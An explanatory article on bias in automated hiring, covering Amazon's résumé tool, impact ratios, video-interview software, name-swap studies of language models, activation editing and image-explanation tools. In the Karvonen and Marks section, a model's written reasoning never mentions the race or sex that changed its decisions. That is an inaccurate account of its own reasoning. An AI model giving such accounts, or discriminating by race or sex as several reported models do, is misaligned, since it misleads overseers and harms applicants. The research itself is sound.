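### How a model could learn to penalise "women's"

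Training on résumés that came mostly from men is not enough on its own to make a model biased, though this is the usual explanation for what happened with Amazon's tool. Suppose that 800 men and 200 women applied in the past, and 50 of the women used the word "women's". If managers hired 10% of the men, 10% of the women and 10% of those 50, the word would not help a model predict who got hired.

If managers instead hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, including 5% of the women who used the word "women's", the overall hiring rate would be 9%. A model trained to predict hiring would then reduce its errors by lowering the score of any résumé containing that word. This is label bias, in which a model learns to predict the unfair decisions recorded in its labels.

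A model could also learn the penalty even if managers had treated every applicant fairly. In the example, "women's" appears on 5% of the résumés sent to Amazon, but it would appear on 12.5% in an otherwise similar group that is half women. A model that looks for people who resemble Amazon's past applicants would therefore penalize the word. Amazon's tool could plausibly have worked this way, because the team wanted to search the web for candidates. Goodman similarly argues that software that looks for résumés like those of existing engineers is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce.

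Dastin does not say what the models were trained to predict, so either explanation could be right. A developer could address the first by training the models to predict something other than past hiring decisions, and the second by changing the group the software compares applicants with.

### How unfair software can get a perfect score

Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40% of each group are well qualified. Managers select 60 of the 80 qualified men but only 18 of the 40 qualified women, and no unqualified applicants. A model that copies all of these decisions is 100% accurate and has an AUC of 1.0 when tested against them.

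If a fairer model selected all 120 qualified applicants, its selections would differ from the managers' decisions for 20 men and 22 women. Its accuracy would be only 86%, so a developer who compared the models by test score would choose the discriminatory one.

A common test for such discrimination is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Here the managers selected 30% of the men and 18% of the women, so the ratio is 18 / 30 = 0.6. Under long-standing US guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is a warning sign. To reach 0.8, the managers would have had to select 24 women. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

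The ratio does not show whether equally qualified people had the same chance. The table compares the original example with two variations. In all three, managers select only qualified people.

| Qualified applicants | Selected | Qualified men selected | Qualified women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 men, 40 women | 60 men, 18 women | 75% | 45% | 0.6 |
| 80 men, 24 women | 60 men, 18 women | 75% | 75% | 0.6 |
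| 80 men, 60 women | 60 men, 30 women | 75% | 50% | 1.0 |

In the second row, the managers treat qualified men and women equally, but the ratio falls below the guideline. In the third, they reject half the qualified women, yet the ratio is perfect. Telling these cases apart requires a separate measure of qualifications, which can also be biased.

The ratio is unreliable when there are few applicants. If an employer selects 6 of 20 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.0. With 300 applicants, a gap as large as 30% versus 18% would arise only about one time in 40 if men and women had the same underlying chance of selection.

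The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and software lowers women's scores by 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small shift. If the employer keeps the top 80% of men, the same cut-off keeps about 71% of women, a ratio of 0.88. If the employer keeps only the top 5% of men, it keeps about 2.6% of women, and the ratio drops to 0.52. A tool meant to pick five people from 100 résumés could therefore pass a check at a lenient cut-off but fail badly at the stricter one used in hiring.

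### Removing gender from the text

Removing any mention of sex before training may not prevent discrimination, because other details can serve as proxies for sex. Amazon tried something similar when it neutralised the terms it had found. Several weak proxies can also add up to a strong one. Suppose women make up 20% of applicants, and three unrelated details, such as a hobby, a degree subject and a turn of phrase, are each twice as common on women's résumés as on men's. If a résumé has all three, the chance that a woman wrote it rises from 20% to 67%. The same can happen with race. Goodman lists postcodes, languages and membership of a Black student union as possible proxies.

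In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues measured how much removing gender words reduces gender bias. They collected 397,340 short online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which stated the occupation, and trained models to predict the occupation from the remaining text. They compared two simpler methods with a deep network that processed the words in order. They trained each model once on the full remaining text and once on the same text without first names, pronouns or titles such as "Mr" and "Ms".

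For each occupation, they subtracted the model's sensitivity for men from its sensitivity for women. If a model recognises 55% of female surgeons and 71% of male ones, for example, the gap is −16 points. They then measured how closely the gap correlated with the share of women in the occupation. A correlation near 1 means that the model recognises women better, relative to men, in occupations with more women.

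| Method | Correlation, full text | Correlation, gender words removed | Predictions that changed when gender words were swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words appear | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Average of word meanings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Deep network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

Removing the gender words narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same, so it was worth doing. But some occupations still had large gaps, and the gaps still correlated with the share of women in each occupation.

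The last column comes from a counterfactual test, in which De-Arteaga and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and so on in the full-text biographies. This is the most direct evidence that the models used gender. The researchers also removed first names from the altered biographies, though, so some of the changes may be due to the missing names. (Later researchers have run similar tests on language models by swapping applicants' names.)

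The surgeon example uses figures from the simplest method, not the deep network. The simpler model recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, an impact ratio of 0.77. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the model recognised. If a recruiter used it to search for surgeons, and a second recruiter ran a model with the same error rates on the results, women's share would fall to about 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds with the deep network, and the underrepresented sex became rarer each time.

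The researchers trained another network to predict a person's sex from the text that remained after the gender words were removed, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. It was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The most informative words included "women", "husband" and "mother". Deleting these would help a little, but so many words correlate with gender that the researchers thought it would not be feasible to delete them all.

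This shows that the text contains information about sex, not that the occupation network uses it, just as an X-ray network may contain information about a patient's age without relying on it. There is some further evidence that the occupation network does use it, because it gave more weight to the word "women" when it was trained without the more obvious gender words. But such weights are an imperfect guide to what determines a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that some of the remaining gaps could exist because men and women in the same occupation specialise in different things.

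They also found a problem with removing words only from the training data. When they gave the network biographies containing "she", it put a lot of weight on the word even though the word was absent from the training data. The network started with word meanings learned from other text, so it could relate "she" to words that were in the training data. An employer that removes gender words before training therefore has to remove them from new applications too.

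*Bias in Bios* is good evidence about proxies but not about label bias, because its labels were people's stated occupations, not managers' decisions. A hiring model trained on decisions that were unfair to women would have both problems, because it could identify women through proxies and would learn from the labels to give them lower scores.

Drage and Mackereth argue more broadly against removing gender and race from hiring software, because both affect a person's whole history and how others judge it, and so cannot be stripped out as separate attributes. Their evidence comes from companies' marketing, not from tests of the software. Removing explicit gender words from the biographies reduced the unfairness but did not eliminate it, which supports a narrower version of the claim.

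### Glasses and bookshelves in video interviews

Some companies hoped to avoid the problems of résumés by analysing video. One was HireVue, a US company whose software analysed applicants' speech and facial expressions. When Reuters reported on Amazon's tool in 2018, HireVue's chief executive said the software helped employers look beyond their usual recruiting networks. But video also shows clothes, lighting and furniture, which a model can use as cues.

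In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from a Munich start-up that estimates applicants' personalities from their voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) explains that the journalists made several hundred clips and tried to change one thing at a time. An actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. They also edited recordings of a diverse group of other people.

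Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* names the company as Retorio. Its software rated the actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. When the journalists put a bookshelf or a picture behind one man, his conscientiousness score rose and his neuroticism score fell significantly. Darkening a Black woman's video made the software rate her less agreeable and more neurotic. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the software was supposed to analyse voices too.

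The edited videos are the stronger evidence. Even a skilled actress can't repeat an answer exactly, so small differences in her delivery may have affected her scores. Adding a bookshelf to an existing recording leaves the person's words and face unchanged. The results show that the software responded to things other than behaviour, but they don't show how often this changed who got a job.

Retorio replied that such factors also count in an ordinary job interview. This may be true, but it weakens the case for using software to make hiring more objective. It also suggests a possible cause, since Retorio says it built its personality model on ratings by other people, so the labels were observers' impressions. If those observers thought people with bookshelves seemed conscientious, the model may have learned to predict their prejudice correctly. Or it may have learned a shortcut the observers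 never used. Testing the finished software can't distinguish these explanations, but showing the same edited videos to human raters could.

The company's co-founder also said the software assists recruiters and is "not an automatic filter", according to MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*. One customer interviewed for that article treated the scores as one of many pieces of information.

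The magazine's journalists themselves tested another product, MyInterview. An applicant answered the questions by reading a German Wikipedia article aloud, and the software rated her a 73% match for an office job. It transcribed the German as meaningless English. A psychologist working with MyInterview explained that the software had inferred personality traits from her voice rather than her words. The test had only one applicant, but no sensible measure of her answers could have produced that score.

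HireVue no longer analyses faces. It announced the change in January 2021, but SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that the company had stopped using the feature in March 2020. A year before the announcement, the privacy group EPIC (2021) had filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, arguing that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

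HireVue gave a different reason for the decision. According to *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), the company's research had found that visual analysis added no significant predictive power once the software had analysed an applicant's language. Though not an admission of bias, this finding undermines the case for having used the feature, since it had exposed applicants to the risk of visual shortcuts for little benefit.

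On the same day, HireVue published an outside audit that found its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness. Drage and Mackereth link the withdrawal to an external audit, but HireVue described the two as separate. The auditors examined one ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, so their finding is weak evidence about HireVue's other products. HireVue's newer models still score what applicants say, and people's word choices can reveal their sex even without a name or a pronoun.

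## Language models that screen job applicants

Amazon built its recruiting tool from ten years of résumés it had received. An employer can now give a job description and a batch of applications to a large language model instead, which is a deep network that developers train to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and then to follow written instructions. An off-the-shelf model has not trained on the employer's past decisions, so it can't have learned to copy them. It may still treat applicants differently by sex or race, because it has learned associations with names and other personal details from its training text.

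Software can use such models in several ways. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, as the pathology models do with tissue images, and the software keeps the résumés whose lists are closest to that of the job description. A chat model can instead rate each résumé on a scale, answer yes or no to whether the applicant should get an interview, or pick the better of two applicants. These formats can give opposite results on sex and race.

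### How a name-swap experiment works

Researchers test for discrimination with a method from labour economics. They make two copies of a résumé, put a name common among White Americans on one and a name common among Black Americans on the other, and ask the model the same question about each. To test for sex discrimination, they use men's and women's names. The qualifications are identical, so a consistent difference in selection rates must come from the names.

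Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models on 24,024 such pairs each, with applications for about 6,000 real US job postings. The models answered yes or no on whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose to invite only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names.

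Decisions that change in opposite directions cancel out in this calculation, so a small average gap can hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but the gap was only 3.0 points, this time in favour of Black names. Some of these differences may be noise, since identical requests can return different answers, as *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found that models for retrieving résumés can react as strongly to edits unrelated to sex or race as to edits that signal them, which suggests that part of the problem is general instability.

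The result of a name-swap test also depends on the names chosen. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, from a pool that earlier researchers built from voter and mortgage records. But a name also suggests education, income and citizenship, so a gap between two names is not purely an effect of race. Swapping names also leaves other proxies, such as colleges and clubs, unchanged. The test doesn't measure whether a model picks good employees, so a model that chose applicants at random would pass.

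### An early result that depended on how common the names were

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added names to the résumés, selected the 10% that best matched each job description, and checked whether one group appeared significantly more often. White names had the advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had it in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names had the advantage over Black men's in all 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation.

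These percentages are shares of the tests. A test counted as favoring White names if the difference in their favor was statistically significant, whatever its size, so the 85.1% does not mean that White applicants got 85.1% of the places.

For the main experiment, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black men's names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When they repeated the experiment with equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models seem to have responded partly to how common a name was.

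The first result still matters, because if White applicants have more common names on average, a model that favours common names will put Black applicants at a disadvantage. But the second result shows that researchers can change the apparent direction of a bias by choosing different names.

### Company details that bring back a hidden bias

By 2025, several experiments had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias in chat models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed this with a plain hiring prompt. Bias was close to zero with all four anti-bias instructions they tested.

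The researchers then kept the instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps across the experiments reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

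The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed an obvious possible cause, the language about diversity from Meta's careers page.

Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This may be partly because a strict cut-off can magnify a small shift in scores, as in the earlier bell-curve example. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

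Removing names did not eliminate the bias. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges.

### Editing the model's internal values

Deleting words from a résumé leaves other clues to race or sex in place, as the occupation experiment with online biographies showed. Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to remove this information inside the network, which may represent different clues in the same way.

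As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which changes from layer to layer. The researchers ran open models on short artificial examples that differed in the person's race or sex, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction *u* that separated the groups. They also calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along that direction. Then, while the model was processing a real résumé, they changed every activation *v* to

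v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the activation's position along the direction. To use invented numbers, suppose White-named examples average 3 on this scale and Black-named examples average 1, so *b* is 2. An activation at 2.7 moves to 2, as does one at 0.8, and everything unrelated to that direction stays the same. The midpoint worked better than zero, which had left some of the models unable to give valid answers.

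The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also reduced the bias towards applicants from historically Black colleges, even though the researchers had calculated the direction from examples that did not involve colleges. Because the edit changed the decisions, it is stronger evidence than a probe would give. Average acceptance rates in unbiased settings moved by at most 1.8 points, and scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

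An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't change its activations, so the model's developer would have to apply the method. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black applicants with White applicants and men with women, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description.

### An advantage for the first applicant listed

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 chat models to choose between pairs of CVs for 70 professions. One CV in each pair had a man's name and the other a woman's, and Rozado repeated each test with the names swapped. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of the 30,690 valid decisions, and every model favoured women. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced the labels between the sexes, the difference disappeared, so the CVs were not the cause.

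The order of the CVs, which is unrelated to sex or merit, affected the models' choices more than the names did. The models chose the first applicant listed 63.5% of the time, and the bias toward the first position was significant in 21 of the 22 models.

When the models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored negligibly higher overall, and the difference was not significant for any single model. A model choosing between two similar CVs has to pick one, so even a very weak preference can decide the result. Thirteen of the tested models had written the CVs, which were closely matched in quality. Near-ties were therefore more likely than in a typical pile of applications, though perhaps not more than on a final shortlist.

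Some researchers recommend side-by-side comparison because they consider relative judgements more consistent, but *Fragile Preferences* (2025) warns that ranking is particularly prone to order effects. An employer can easily detect this problem by running each comparison in both orders and counting how often the winner changes.

### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now use a language model to write or polish their résumés, and the employer may use the same model to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write a new opening summary for each of 2,245 résumés from before such tools were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human-written original.

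Self-preference is the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the human-written one. After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other features of the writing, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. At 82%, GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100. GPT-4o and two other models often chose their own summaries even when human judges thought the human-written original was better.

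"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name for this effect. When models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the effect was much weaker and varied by model, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Much of the advantage over human writers could therefore come from a general preference for how language models write, in which case using any good model would help an applicant.

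In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants whose summary was written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. A name-swap test would not detect it, because the cue is writing style rather than sex or race.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut self-preference from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3. Adding two small models with little self-preference and taking a majority vote cut it to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama 3.3.

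Most of the improvement for GPT-4o in the second result could come from adding noise. If two coin tosses replaced the small models, the vote would follow the large model three-quarters of the time, which would halve self-preference from 82% to 41%. The lower figure also doesn't show that the panel picks better applicants.

### Why studies disagree about the direction

Gao and colleagues' experiment suggests that the direction of the bias depends partly on a model's age. GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.1 points and men's names by 1.9. Every significant gap in the models from 2024 or later favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or women's names, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues think developers' later training may first have overcorrected the original bias and then moved closer to neutral. That is plausible, but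 they tested only one model from 2023 and did not test the training itself.

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several mid-sized open models to choose between equally qualified men and women for 332,044 real job postings. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

Keita and colleagues asked five older models to estimate salaries instead. They gave the models twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. All five models estimated higher pay for the men's versions, by 1% to 2.8%. One of them was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women when choosing candidates in Rozado's comparisons, so the same model can favour different sexes in different tasks.

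The salary gap was due to wording as well as names, since the men's versions had words such as "technical" where the women's had "understanding". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues kept the wording identical and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of the four models still estimated higher pay for men with the prompt for an ordinary recruiter, but only one did with the prompt for a senior HR expert.

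| Study | Task | Which group had the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumés to a job description | White and men's names; Black names when names were equally common |
| Karvonen and Marks | Yes or no to an interview, with company details | Black applicants and women |
| Rozado | Choose one of two CVs | Women |
| Rozado | Rate each CV separately | Women, by a negligible amount |
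| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Recommend a man or a woman for an interview | Mostly men |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone interview | White and men's names in 2023; later neither, or Black and women's names |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men |

The wording of the job advert may also matter. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job-seekers and rated their interest in adverts. Exclusionary wording produced substantial differences by race but almost none by sex. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a test in a Japanese setting, suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

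Five leading models favoured women overall but put Black men at a disadvantage, according to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary by the researchers who tested them. Analysing sex and race separately can hide this pattern.

Some apparent biases may not be robust. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran committed to their analysis in advance and changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Whether the model rated or ranked the applications made about as much difference as the applicants' race or sex.

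So a claim that a model is biased for or against women is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the prompt and the names used. These experiments tested general models with the researchers' own prompts, not the commercial products that employers buy. Even the 2026 tests lag behind the technology, since the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models that Gao and colleagues tested were small ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

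### Do human reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Human review helps only if the reviewers notice the tool's mistakes.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for an interview. Two were qualified White men, two were qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified, so anyone who left out the unqualified applicant had to favour one group. A simulated AI recommended applicants, and the researchers controlled its bias.

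For high-status jobs, participants favoured the White applicants 49% of the time when they saw no recommendation. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other applicants. When the AI favoured White applicants about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. Participants often followed the recommendations even if they called them poor.

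These figures make the experiment look more damning than it is. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so a participant who used the AI to break a tie did not end up with a worse one. Nobody could have detected the bias from a single set of five applicants. The AI also never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the results don't show whether people would follow plainly bad advice. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although those with hiring experience did not seem to behave differently.

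Discrimination is hardest to spot when applicants are equally qualified. A reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time can't tell that the software has favoured the same group in hundreds of others. To find the pattern, someone has to compare selection rates across many decisions.

Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make participants up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct before-and-after comparisons was statistically significant.

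### How human recruiters compare

Human recruiters discriminate too. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictional résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Gao and colleagues report that résumés with White names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a larger experiment, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Keita and colleagues put the gap in that experiment at 2.1 points, while Gao and colleagues use 1.6 points, the gap within individual employers. GPT-3.5 was therefore about as biased as these companies or somewhat more biased, depending on which figure is used. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

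Comparing gaps in percentage points can mislead when overall callback rates differ. In the 2004 experiment, about 9.7% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names received callbacks. The impact ratio, which is the second rate divided by the first, was 0.67. If a tool accepted 80% of White applicants, the same 3.2-point gap would give a ratio of 0.96.

Field evidence also suggests that AI can improve interviewing, a different part of hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

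According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, although professional recruiters had predicted worse results. 18% more applicants started work, and 17% more were still there after 30 days. These figures compare shares of all applicants, so the proportion of new employees who stayed was about the same.

About 7% of the AI interviews ran into technical problems, and recruiters needed roughly twice as long to review the notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice still picked the AI. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can collect useful information in an interview, but the AI did not select anyone, and an overall increase in job offers does not show that the process was fairer to any particular group.

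### Can a tested model be fairer than the process it replaces?

On the available figures, a language model can screen applicants with less racial bias than large US companies show. GPT-5.4-mini's racial gap was 0.14 points, compared with at least 1.6 points among the companies. Its gap between the sexes was 0.11 points, and neither of the model's gaps was distinguishable from zero. A model is also much easier to test. An employer can run thousands of matched résumés through it before using it, and repeat the test after every update. Kline and colleagues had to send 83,000 applications to measure discrimination by people, and an employer can't easily run matched résumés past its own recruiters, who may remember the first copy when they see the second. If the model fails, its developer may be able to correct it, as the editing experiment showed.

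This argument applies only to the set-up that someone has tested. Karvonen and Marks made apparently fair models biased by adding a few paragraphs about the company, so a good result with a generic prompt is weak evidence of how the same model will behave with an employer's own prompt. A gap that favours Black applicants or women is also unequal treatment, even if it runs against the historical pattern.

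A biased model can also affect more applicants than a biased recruiter, who screens for only one employer. Applicants who try another company may be screened by the same model again. Gao and colleagues note that virtually all of the 500 largest US companies use screening software from Workday, which is facing a discrimination lawsuit.

The average recruiter is also a poor benchmark for any particular employer, whose own recruiters may be better or worse. Before switching to a model, an employer could give the same matched résumés to the model and to its current recruiters, with each recruiter seeing only one version of each résumé. Otherwise the employer may know that the model is fair by some general standard, but not whether it is fairer than the people it would replace.

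## Whether explanation tools reveal the wrong cue

A name-swap test works only if someone already suspects that names matter. The developers of an image classifier may not suspect rulers, scanner marks or colour charts, because people learn to ignore them. Explanation tools show which parts of an input affected a model's output, and people hope to use them to spot cues that nobody had thought to test.

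### Heat maps and greyed-out patches

The most common tool for images is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a trained network's output for one image. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another kind, Grad-CAM, uses values from one of the network's last layers and gives a blurrier map.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the network, but not which features it used there. A bright area over a mole could mean that the network used the mole's border, colour or size. A cue that affects the whole image, such as the lighting, has no particular location for the map to highlight.

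Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME divides an image into patches, greys out random combinations of them and records the model's output each time. It then looks for a simple formula that gives each patch a weight and adds the weights up, by minimising

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²,

where z is an altered image, f(z) is the model's output, g(z) is the formula's estimate, and π(z) is larger for images closer to the original. A limit on the number of patches keeps the result readable.

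In an invented example, a photograph has two patches, an animal and some snow. The model gives a 90% chance of "wolf" for the full picture, 85% with the animal greyed out, 20% with the snow greyed out and 15% with both greyed out. LIME's formula then starts at 15 points and adds 5 if the animal is visible and 70 if the snow is visible, so LIME highlights the snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone isn't confined to any one patch of the image. LIME's formula can also fit the model badly if the effect of one patch depends heavily on the others.

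### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model. They built a simple classifier on top of part of a Google image network and trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. When tested on 60 other photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

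The researchers showed ten of the wolf-husky classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. After the students saw LIME's explanations, the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

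No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking a second time. The students saw only a bad model, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations help people tell bad models from good ones.

Another experiment in the paper does address this, though its models were not deep networks. A text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was 94.0% accurate on a held-out test, partly because it used words from message headers. One of these words, "Posting", appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A version trained without many of these words was 88.6% accurate on the held-out test but did better on web pages from elsewhere (69.0% against 57.3%). Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two models usually picked the better one, although the worse one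 had the higher held-out score.

Snow and message headers are easy to recognise as wrong cues once someone points them out, but a doctor might find it harder to judge whether a highlighted patch of lung is one.

### The copyright tag on the horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared a deep network with an older kind of image classifier on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) The two models found horses about equally well, with average precision scores of 81.6% and 80.5%.

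The deep network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse, and it classified a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture. Removing the tag barely affected the deep network, so this famous shortcut is not an example of a deep learning failure. Most horse photographs had no tag, so the older model must have used other evidence too.

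Lapuschkin and colleagues had a program shrink the heat maps to the same size and group similar ones, so that a person could look at a few groups instead of inspecting thousands of maps. The maps for the older model's horse pictures fell into four groups, which highlighted horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding scenery.

Grouping also exposed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when inspecting heat maps by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

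The tag and the padding were easy to group because they appeared in nearly the same place each time. A ruler that lies at a different angle in every photograph would probably be harder to find by grouping.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

Using a heat map to find the wrong cue assumes that the map reflects what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so the heat map should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same.

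Maps from two other methods still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network had been reset, even though the pattern of pixels counting for and against the prediction no longer matched the original. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the difference.

The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. A map that outlines a tumour may therefore show only where the tumour's edges are.

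These results depend partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. These images are more like a photo of a mole beside a ruler than single-digit images are, because almost any map of a single digit will highlight the digit.

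### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

A later study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs with planted cues. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. The researchers classed a network as relying on a cue if adding it changed more than 85% of predictions of other classes to the class that had the cue in training, and as normal if it changed less than 10%.

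The researchers then ran both kinds of network on images with the tag and compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated maps score close to 0.

| Images | Heat-map method | Network that relied on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
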